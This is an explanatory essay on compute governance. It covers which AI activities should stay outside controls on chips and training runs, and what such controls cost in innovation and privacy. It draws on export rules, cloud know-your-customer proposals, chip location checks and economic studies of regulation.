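# When compute governance should not apply: criteria for leaving some AI activities unrestricted

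## What is compute governance, and what does it mean to leave an activity outside it?

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it depends on. A government may restrict who can buy advanced chips, ask cloud companies who is renting them, or attach legal duties to any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The United States has limited exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the models trained with the most computing power. The researchers who made the fullest case for this approach also argue that it should not cover most computing. An exemption here means any provision or design choice that leaves an activity outside a compute control. Advocates disagree with critics, and with one another, about how far exemptions should go.

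### Chips, operations, training and inference

"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and also the chips that supply it. Most of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers originally designed to draw images. They suit AI because they do many calculations at once. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

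FLOP is a number of operations, and FLOP per second is the speed at which a machine performs them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of a machine that runs at one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second for a whole day, and so performs 86,400 petaFLOP, a little under 10^20 operations. The difference matters in law because rules about models are usually based on the total, while rules about data centres are usually based on the speed.

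In training, a developer builds a model by feeding it enormous numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The heaviest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A single inference needs far less compute than a training run, but there are a great many of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that inference takes up most AI compute, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

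AI jobs differ in size by many orders of magnitude. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that one training run of a Meta recommendation model on a standard advertising dataset takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's report on the same international assessment.

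Sastry and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023, can do 990 trillion operations per second and achieves about 30% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need more than 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need about six and a half months and would draw more than 25 megawatts, not including cooling.

### Why governments reach for the hardware

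Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. One is that compute is detectable, because large clusters occupy buildings the size of several football fields and need power connections to match. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

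Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is quantifiable too, because inspectors can count chips and manufacturers publish their speeds. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by the developers themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

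The last property is a concentrated supply chain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for fabricating the most advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that those chips require, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of all AI computing capacity. A government that can influence a few companies can therefore influence most of the supply.

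With a resource of this kind governments can do three things, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means finding out who is building what. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the US government of very large training runs; before that, officials usually learned of a new model when the public did. (The order lapsed when the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.)

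Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, gives academics access to computing they could not afford at market prices.

Enforcement means using the hardware to make people follow a rule. One proposal is a chip that communicates at full speed with a small approved group of other chips and only slowly with the rest. Buyers could use these chips for ordinary work but could not link tens of thousands of them to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). No such chip existed when Heim, Anderljung and Belfield described the idea in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024).

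### Five limits from the advocates themselves

That essay also states the principle behind exemptions most plainly: "some things are better ungoverned." Its three writers were among the nineteen who wrote the longer paper with Sastry a month earlier, and both texts set out the same five limits. The limits address the worry that, because people now use computing in nearly everything they do, a government with power over all of it could read private activity, leak trade secrets, slow the economy and entrench itself.

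The first limit exempts small-scale computing, and computing unrelated to AI, from the controls. Sastry and colleagues argue that many of the harms they fear from controls are worst if every machine is covered at every scale, and that such breadth is unnecessary because the compute behind frontier models is reasonably easy to tell apart from the rest. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where some of them worked, contrasts data centres the size of football fields with a PlayStation 5 or a small academic cluster. Sastry and colleagues add that some conflicts between monitoring and privacy remain even in the largest clusters.

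The two also differ in price. Sastry and colleagues say that 10^26 operations would cost a cloud customer at least $100 million. Their own inputs, including a rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, imply more than $500 million; the $100 million figure fits a model the size of GPT-4. No hobbyist and hardly any university laboratory would pay either amount.

The chip figure is more out of date. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's output of the most advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. This is a share of manufacturing output in a narrower class of chip, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1%, but it does show that AI hardware now accounts for a substantial share of the most advanced production. The same four companies used over 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth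 memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, which suggests that memory and packaging now distinguish AI chips from other chips better than the logic dies do.

When a control does apply to computers that hold personal or commercial secrets, it should collect as little information as possible to protect privacy. A know-your-customer check, which requires a cloud provider to verify who is renting its machines, could apply only to direct buyers of very large amounts of computing power and could use records the provider already keeps for billing, such as hours of chip use. Sastry and colleagues hope that future hardware will let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules.

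Another limit is that compute restrictions are mostly ex ante controls, which act before any harm occurs, as a licence, a cap or a refusal to sell does. Ex post controls, such as damages, fines and prosecution, act afterwards. Compute restrictions can hinder good projects as well as bad ones, since both use the same chips. Governments usually prefer to penalise harm once it has happened, and Heim and colleagues think this is probably right for many of the problems AI causes, especially misuse. They would keep compute restrictions for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security.

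Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to supervise training rather than wait until a model is in use or has caused harm. First, copies of a trained model run on modest hardware, and people can share or steal them, so a regulator cannot expect to find every copy. Second, the damage may not depend on how much a model is used, since it needs to design a dangerous pathogen only once for the design to spread. These are good reasons to supervise the training of the most capable models, but they are hard to reconcile with the exemption for small-scale computing. A small model with the same dangerous skill would be just as hard to trace in use and much harder to notice in training.

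The last two limits are regular review and safeguards. Regulators should review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, because as technology changes, a rule may miss a newly dangerous technique or keep restricting something that anyone can already buy. Any control should also come with safeguards, preferably written into statute. Substantive safeguards restrict what a regulator may impose, what information it may demand and from whom; a limit on who falls under the rules is itself an exemption. Procedural safeguards include public consultation, protection for whistleblowers and review by the courts. Sastry and colleagues argue that these safeguards matter more as compute becomes more important, because mismanaging it would then do more damage.

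They acknowledge that if governments follow their advice, many AI capabilities, including risky ones, will become achievable on "ungovernable" compute, as better methods and cheaper chips lower the cost of any given capability. By "ungovernable" they mean compute that governments should leave alone because controlling it would either fail or do too much collateral damage. They propose using the powerful, governed machines early to build defences against cyberattacks and biological threats from the ungoverned ones. This will work only if the defences are ready before the capabilities spread.

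Some proposals for controlling compute would cover consumer hardware too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists monitoring or restricting consumer compute among its measures, including limits on sales of personal computers. The disagreement is about how much danger small machines could pose, and how soon.

### Five kinds of exemption

Legislators can draw the boundary in several ways, and each goes wrong differently.

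Policymakers can draw the line by amount of compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes a set threshold, and models below it do not face the extra duties. A threshold is simple to state but a poor guide to what a specialised model can do. Executive Order 14110 accounted for this by setting a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data that was a thousand times lower than its general one.

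Rules can also set the boundary by type of hardware. The US export controls of October 2022 covered data-centre chips but exempted consumer-grade ones, such as those in gaming machines. This protects ordinary buyers without anyone having to ask what they are doing. The protection would be less reliable if developers learned to train large models on many linked gaming chips, which Sastry and colleagues considered infeasible at the time but could not rule out.

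An exemption by actor depends on who is computing. The identity checks in Executive Order 14110 applied to foreign customers of American cloud companies but not to domestic ones. Exemptions of this type give customers a reason to disguise who they are, and so do the checks. Ansari notes that if one provider turns a customer away, the customer can split the work among several others or go abroad.

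An exemption by purpose depends on what the computing is for. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across the countries it studied. Purpose is probably the boundary closest to what people care about, and the hardest to check from outside. An inspector cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by a data centre's electricity consumption alone. Software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to fool it.

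Finally, a law can treat models differently based on how they are released. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others release an open-weight model, publishing its weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. An exemption for open-weight models would free their developers from some duties in return for openness. Such an exemption is hard to take back, because once the weights are public, people may be able to use the model without going through a cloud company or chip seller.

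Actual rules combine these boundaries. The cloud checks in Executive Order 14110 applied only to foreign customers who were buying enough compute for a very large training run. An activity can also be exempt in practice without any legislator having decided that it should be, because the rules don't mention it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU and US thresholds with the UK's voluntary approach and found that none of the three attached any obligation to inference, or running a model.

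An activity outside compute controls is still subject to other laws. Someone who uses a small model on a laptop to defraud pensioners commits fraud, and a hospital that runs a diagnostic model on its own server must protect patient confidentiality and follow any applicable rules on medical devices. Victims can still sue. Under the EU AI Act, the ordinary duties for general-purpose models apply even below the compute threshold, where only the additional duties are lifted. Defence is the least clear case. Military AI usually has its own legal rules, but governments often do not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist.

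## What do compute controls cost innovation and competition?

An exemption gives up some control over AI, so the case for one depends partly on how much economic harm the control would have done. Critics of compute governance worry especially that people may never try useful things if they need permission first, and that whoever grants permission may protect the companies that already lead. Studies of French labour law and European privacy law have both found substantial harms of roughly this kind, but only part of that evidence applies to AI.

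### The argument against asking first

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer contrasts two defaults for technology policy. In Thierer's view, the field is divided over whether inventors should need officials' approval before they develop and release something new. Those who would require approval follow the precautionary principle, which restricts a new technology until its developers prove that it is harmless. Thierer defends the opposite default, which he calls permissionless innovation. Under it, anyone may experiment, society deals with problems if they arise, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop an experiment in advance.

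Thierer argues that nobody can foresee which uses of a new technology will turn out to be valuable, so people have to find out by trying. A rule that stops them from trying also prevents anyone from learning what benefits were lost. He borrows a distinction between seen and unseen effects from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat to explain why regulators notice the accidents a new product causes but nobody notices the products that were never made.

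Thierer's main example is the internet, whose rules prohibited commercial use until 1989. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending e-mail for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal and antisocial. He thinks the people behind the rule meant well but couldn't imagine what they were preventing. Online shops, search engines and social networks followed once the network opened to business. The example is unusually clear because the restriction ended, which let people compare the years before and after, a comparison they can't make while a restriction stays in place.

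The ARPAnet example, though, has weaknesses as a precedent for AI. ARPAnet was a government network, so the ban was closer to an owner setting rules for its own property than to regulation of private business. We also can't infer from one spectacular success how many blocked experiments would have been worth having. And rules can have unseen benefits as well as unseen costs, since nobody can point to the disaster that a rule prevented.

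Thierer (2023) applies the argument to AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, where he objects to a proposal for "unlawfulness by default", under which developers would have to show that a system is harmless before deploying it. He expects this rule to lead to fewer products, higher prices and fewer jobs, and to slow developers' learning because they would make fewer mistakes to learn from. He cites a claim that regulation had these effects on nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States, but gives no figures for it.

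Thierer also doubts that governments would restrict computing power while they are paying for more of it. US agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in the 2022 fiscal year, 209% more than in 2018. In March 2023, the same month that an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, the British government promoted a £900 million plan for AI research computing and a new supercomputer. This is a good objection to a worldwide cap on computing but a weaker one to rules about the largest training runs, because a government can buy supercomputers and still require companies to report what they train. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that Thierer is also sceptical that China would follow the same rules. If he is right, a country that licenses its own developers could fall behind one that doesn't.

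In 2014 he accepted restrictions where someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. In 2023 he wrote that precaution may be necessary for pervasive police use of facial recognition and, to some degree, for autonomous weapons. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute restrictions for very large harms. The two positions are closer than their language suggests, and much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as serious harm and who has to prove it. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a blog post on the same debate, concedes that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm.

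The strength of the argument depends on the type of control. It applies strongly to a licence, because a developer can't start without one, and even more strongly to a fixed cap, because nobody can get permission to exceed it. It applies less to a duty to notify the government of a large training run, because the developer can carry on after sending the notice.

The experiments that Thierer most wants to protect, by amateur coders and small start-ups, use far too little computing to reach a high threshold. But many of those people build on models trained by large companies. If a control delays or prevents one such model, it also holds back everything others would have made with it, so counting only the few regulated developers understates the effect on innovation. Sastry and colleagues recognise this danger in proposals to concentrate the most advanced development in one joint project. They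 write that society might lose the creativity of the market unless many people could build on the results. They also agree with Thierer that the freedom to compute without permission is a large part of why digital technology has contributed so much to economic growth.

### Who would grant the permission?

A second objection is that regulation can concentrate power in AI companies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possible licences for frontier models. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning teaching organisation fast.ai, says the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If the law demands such a guarantee, he argues, a company can comply only by keeping the model to itself and selling restricted access, which gives people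 inside the company a much more powerful tool than everyone outside has.

He expects the gap to grow, because people with full access to one model can use it to build the next. They can study and change its weights, and have it produce training data. Licensing would make catching up even harder, since a newcomer would need approval to build anything as good as the current best model. The licensing board would be an obvious target for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body meant to supervise it.

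Sastry and colleagues take this seriously and cite both Howard and Thierer. They warn that powerful actors, including companies, may try to use a government's authority over compute for their own ends. They add that centralised power has historically entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to bad economic decisions. An attacker could also take over a remote off switch, and a central record of who owns which chips would be worth stealing.

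AI companies certainly had an opportunity for regulatory capture. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", and that Microsoft's president soon said something similar. Howard points out that many of the people who wrote the white paper had connections to OpenAI or Google. Five of the nineteen authors on the paper by Sastry and colleagues worked at OpenAI. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with nothing to gain.

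The large companies disagreed about licensing, however. IBM told the White House that it would be "an enormous obstacle", and both IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies, according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). If licensing protected big companies in general, these two should have welcomed it. It might still protect whichever companies are ahead from everyone else, including other big companies.

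Howard also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. He says controls would leave the frontier to a few companies, but also that controls can't work, because thieves can copy a model and any large company or government could spend the roughly $100 million he thought it took to train one. If the second claim is right, the few companies would not keep their advantage for long. Howard could reply that the rules would then stop only honest newcomers. That would be bad, but it's a much smaller danger than the one he describes.

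He would rather regulate how people use models, through rules for high-risk applications, liability for those who cause harm, and a duty to disclose connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure such as a chemical laboratory. These measures would leave anyone free to train a model. He defends them by saying that development cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But he also expects people to steal powerful models, and training those models is what makes the theft possible.

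Power would be concentrated even without regulation. Howard himself cites Google, which has more data than anyone else, designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI have made computing deals with large American technology companies. These start-ups include Mistral, a French company that had presented itself as a European champion. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, described a shortage of Nvidia's leading chips so severe that firms used the chips as security for loans. It attributes both the demand and the shortage partly to public policy.

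Even without compute controls, a few suppliers have much of the control over who gets compute. But a government's refusal is more final than a supplier's, because a start-up that one cloud company turns away can try another, while one that fails to get a licence cannot apply elsewhere in that country.

### French firms just below 50 employees

When French companies reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold in *The impact of regulation on innovation* to measure how regulation affects invention.

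One study matched patents to tax records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the sample. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with firm size, drops just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly.

That drop could have another cause, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products grew. Among 20,640 manufacturing exporters, a 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1% on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, apparently because they did not want to grow past the threshold.

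To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the researchers treated the rules as a tax on the profits of firms above the size threshold. In their model, a tax at rate τ makes patenting rise more slowly with firm size. The slope of that rise above the threshold, divided by the slope below it, equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where η describes how steeply research costs rise as a firm does more research. They took η = 1.5 from earlier work and measured a ratio of 0.949, which gives a tax of about 2.6%. In the model, this tax reduces innovation across the economy by 5.7% and lowers annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

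The 5.7% estimate is much less certain than the drop below 50 employees. The study's two slopes, 1.801 and 1.709, differ by less than the standard error of the first (0.105), so on this comparison alone, the true tax could be zero. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in the slopes, the middle half of their results ran from about 1% to 10.5%. A separate calculation from the export data gave a loss of 14.4%, but only for exporting manufacturers.

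Incremental patents fell, but the rules did not reduce radical inventions, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold wants to end up well beyond it. But Aghion and colleagues cite other studies of labour law in which stronger protection against dismissal was associated with more innovation.

A developer whose planned model would slightly exceed a compute threshold can avoid the extra duties by training a slightly smaller one. A company at the frontier has little reason to do this, because it expects its next model to need far more compute than its last. Developers trying to catch up are the most likely to limit their models this way, so a threshold may harm competition more than progress at the frontier.

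The French estimate of 5.7% does not carry over to compute controls. About four fifths of it comes from firms doing less research at a given size, because the model's tax takes a share of every extra euro of profit. A duty to report a training run costs roughly the same however much the developer earns, so it works more like an entry fee and hardly discourages a large company from growing. The estimate also leaves out whatever employees gained from the works councils and safety committees.

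### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison for the effect of an entry fee. It took effect in May 2018 and required app developers, among other things, to let customers see, correct and erase their personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that half as many new apps entered the market in the following quarters. In their model of the long-run market, the law reduced both total app use and consumer surplus (the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third.

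NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of new apps fell by 47% and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. The second figure is the best evidence here for Thierer's argument. The number of successes fell almost as much as the total, as one would expect if developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If the law had discouraged only apps that nobody wanted, the number of successes would hardly have changed.

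A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of GDPR, since it lacks a key variable and a control condition, which would be a comparable set of apps that GDPR did not affect. Without a control condition, a change in Google's own store policy at about the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the law. This criticism is about exits, but the figures for new apps may well have the same problem.

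After GDPR, apps became less intrusive, which gave people more reason to trust them. But total use still fell in the model of Janßen and colleagues, so any extra trust did not make up for the missing apps. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by supporters of regulation, that rules attract customers by creating trust. The argument may be stronger for AI sold to hospitals or banks, which might refuse any system that no outsider has checked. Even then, it supports testing and certification more than compute controls, because a cap on training or an identity check at a cloud company gives the buyer very little information about whether the finished product is safe.

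The biggest difference between apps and frontier AI is who has to comply. One person with a laptop can write an app, and a few thousand euros of legal advice may cost more than the app will ever earn. Nobody like that will train a model with 10^26 operations. The app study is therefore a reason to worry about rules that apply to everyone, and about high thresholds that gradually come to cover more people. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a know-your-customer threshold that looks high today could eventually cover a sizeable part of the AI industry as companies use more computing.

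### What compliance would cost a developer

The threshold matters because a fixed reporting cost is a much larger burden on a small training run than on a large one. Suppose a reporting duty costs a developer $1 million for each model it covers, a figure chosen for illustration and not taken from any law. A run of 10^26 operations costs more than $500 million at the rental price that Sastry and colleagues used, so the duty would add less than 0.2%. For a start-up that spends $2 million on training, it would add 50%. A high threshold exempts the start-up, but companies just above the threshold are less protected as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell to a tenth of that level, the large run would cost about $50 million and the duty would add 2%.

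Delay can cost far more than paperwork. At the same rental price, a cluster of 20,000 chips costs about $2.7 million a day. Keeping it idle for a month while waiting for a licence would cost a developer about $80 million, or eighty times the assumed cost of reporting. The developer would probably find other work for the chips, so this is close to a worst case. Still, policymakers who are worried about innovation should care more about delays than about paperwork.

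A useful estimate of compliance costs would come from neither developers, who have a reason to overstate them, nor a bill's sponsors, who have a reason to understate them. It would also exclude safety testing that a company would have done anyway.

Harm is also a cost, but the price of an AI model may not include it. A company takes account of its own losses, and it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a stranger could use its model to do $10 billion of damage to other people. A rule costing $1 million would be worth having if it cut the chance of that event by just one in ten thousand. It would be very hard to show whether a reporting duty has an effect that small. In cases like this, the result may depend almost entirely on who has the burden of proof, which Thierer would place on the regulator.

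## How much privacy do compute controls take away?

A duty to report a training run may cost a large developer little money, but it gives a government new information. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this loss of privacy, so they want any control to collect as little as possible. Officials can learn who is renting a machine from an identity check at a cloud company, but if they inspect the work on that machine, they could see medical records or an unreleased model. Even people who are exempt from recent American rules often have to disclose a good deal about themselves to prove it.

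### Identity checks at cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), traces the proposal to a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who use American servers and to Executive Order 14110 on AI.

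These two aims call for very different checks. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a check meant to catch hackers has to cover small accounts. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a free trial provides. The proposal used one identification programme for both aims, and it extended to very small accounts. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) lists free trials among the covered services. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, adds proxy services, domain-name lookups and the networks that deliver web pages faster.

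The Center for Democracy & Technology's statement *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* lists the records a provider would have had to keep about each foreign customer, including name, address, telephone number, payment card or cryptocurrency wallet, and the internet address and time of every visit to the account. The Department of Commerce could have demanded these records at any time.

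Americans were exempt from this record-keeping. But a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so it would have had to demand proof of status from Americans too, and they would have lost some of the privacy the exemption was meant to protect.

Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer whose purchase "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would have "known" of such a purchase even if it was aware only that one was highly probable. CDT objected that the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may tell the government about their customers, forbids disclosing these details without a subpoena or other legal process. It asked the department to drop the reporting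 requirement, limit it to companies the Act doesn't cover, or explain how it could be reconciled with the Act.

The privacy objection is strongest against the transfer of data from the provider to the government. Any cloud company that charges for its service already knows how its customers pay, but the transfer would have let officials see those records without first persuading anyone that they had a reason to.

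Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary grant further exemptions and impose special conditions on customers from particular countries. The department had not finalized the proposal when Executive Order 14110 lapsed, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rested instead on the 2021 order, which President Trump had issued at the end of his first term.

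*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that cloud providers record and verify the identity of customers, including domestic ones, only if they use compute at frontier levels. This would subject a handful of American AI companies to more scrutiny than the Commerce proposal would, but it could mean less for everyone else, because providers that check the size of a purchase first would not need to ask small customers where they come from.

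### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the law used to be much less clear about a Chinese company that rented the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, addressed this in an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries that include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

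National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed used in the export rules, in one data centre or across several that share their work. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could do all the training for AlphaFold 2 in less than a week. So even a Chinese company could do a good deal of serious scientific work below the threshold, without a licence.

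Chip export controls can lead to questions about even small data centre customers. A company that ships chips to a foreign data centre must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether companies or people from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a note in the rule that refers to "any data center customers" and sets no minimum size. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a restricted use.

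Information about ownership therefore passes from the customer to the data centre, then to the chip supplier, and to the US government if it asks. The supplier learns who the data centre's customers are, which many businesses would rather keep to themselves. Holland & Knight explain that the licence requirement also covers a customer from an unlisted country who is training models for a Chinese company, so a data centre may also need to ask its customers whom they work for.

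The rule also has an exemption based on purpose, for commercial recommender systems such as those that suggest products in an online shop. The bureau reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The computing must be used only for these systems, and anyone relying on the exemption must file a report. A data centre's operator can read a customer's description of its business, but would have to inspect the work itself to be sure the chips ran nothing else.

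A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, provided the government gets monthly reports. Exempt companies avoid the wait for a licence but gain almost no privacy. According to National Law Review, the reports must name everyone involved in the transaction and their ultimate parents, and state the product, quantity, destination and date.

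### What a provider can infer from its own records

A regulator can't judge danger well from a customer's identity alone, so it may also want to know what the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already hold much of the relevant data, which they need for billing and to keep their machines running well. Providers could probably use this data to work out how much compute a job has used, and whether it is large-scale training or inference, without opening the customer's files.

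A provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips rented, the rental time and the chips' speed, all of which it already knows. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^24 operations even if every chip ran at full speed throughout, which never happens. That is less than 3% of a 10^26-operation threshold, so the provider can use billing records to rule out a frontier training run on that account without asking what the customer was doing.

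The type of job is harder to identify. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at regular intervals, so the traffic between them is heavy, and both traffic and power use follow a steady rhythm. Inference usually runs on smaller groups of chips that work independently, and demand for it rises during the day and falls at night. Software can learn these patterns, which explains the 95% accuracy that Ansari reports, but Heim and colleagues list evasion by customers as an unsolved problem.

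Classification mistakes would matter for privacy as well as safety. If one in twenty harmless jobs looked like a frontier training run, a provider with 10,000 customers could investigate hundreds of customers needlessly. It could avoid nearly all of these inquiries by checking the bill first and classifying only the jobs large enough to matter.

Records of this kind can reveal business secrets even though they contain no code. A sudden rise in chip use may show that a company has begun training its next model, and the end of the run gives a clue to the release date. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI, so a company's cloud provider may be its competitor. The provider has this information with or without regulation, but a reporting duty would create a second copy that someone could leak or steal.

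Billing and traffic records also don't contain some facts. Heim and colleagues give as examples the kind of data a developer trained on and whether it ran a particular safety test. To verify either, a provider would currently need direct access to the customer's code and data.

### Verifying where a chip is

A location check shows the chip's maker, and possibly a government, roughly where a chip is. It doesn't have to reveal who is using the chip or what for. One method times a signal between the chip and a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by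 delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the key and is answering from another machine.

This precision is often enough to identify a region but far too low to identify a building. That helps protect privacy, but it makes enforcement harder near a border. For example, a circle of 1,000 kilometres around Hanoi includes a large part of southern China.

The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location and to report any that turn up elsewhere. Interest in it grew in November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of Congress circulated revised language from this bill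 and three others to include in the annual defence bill. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions. The text was not final at the start of December, so it was unclear exactly which chips a location requirement would exempt.

Nvidia argued against built-in controls in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that back doors and kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments, because anyone who discovered such a control could use it. He did not object to software that customers choose to install and can control, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

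The two positions are partly compatible. A program that reports a location cannot shut down a hospital's computers, so Reber's best argument does not apply to it. But the new checks are compulsory for the providers concerned, whereas his comparison with a lost phone depended on the owner's consent. His warning still counts against proposals to let someone disable or slow chips remotely.

Compute controls take little privacy away from a data centre, since a building with its own power connection is hard to hide anyway. Applying the same check to a gaming computer would mean monitoring a private person's property in their home. Exempting consumer chips would avoid this, and it would weaken the controls only slightly as long as nobody can train a frontier model on large numbers of them.

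### Inspecting the work, or proving that it kept the rules

Inspecting the work itself is the most intrusive control. Someone who can read a training run's code and data can see the developer's methods and any personal information in the data. The people described in that data didn't agree to the inspection and may never have heard of the developer.

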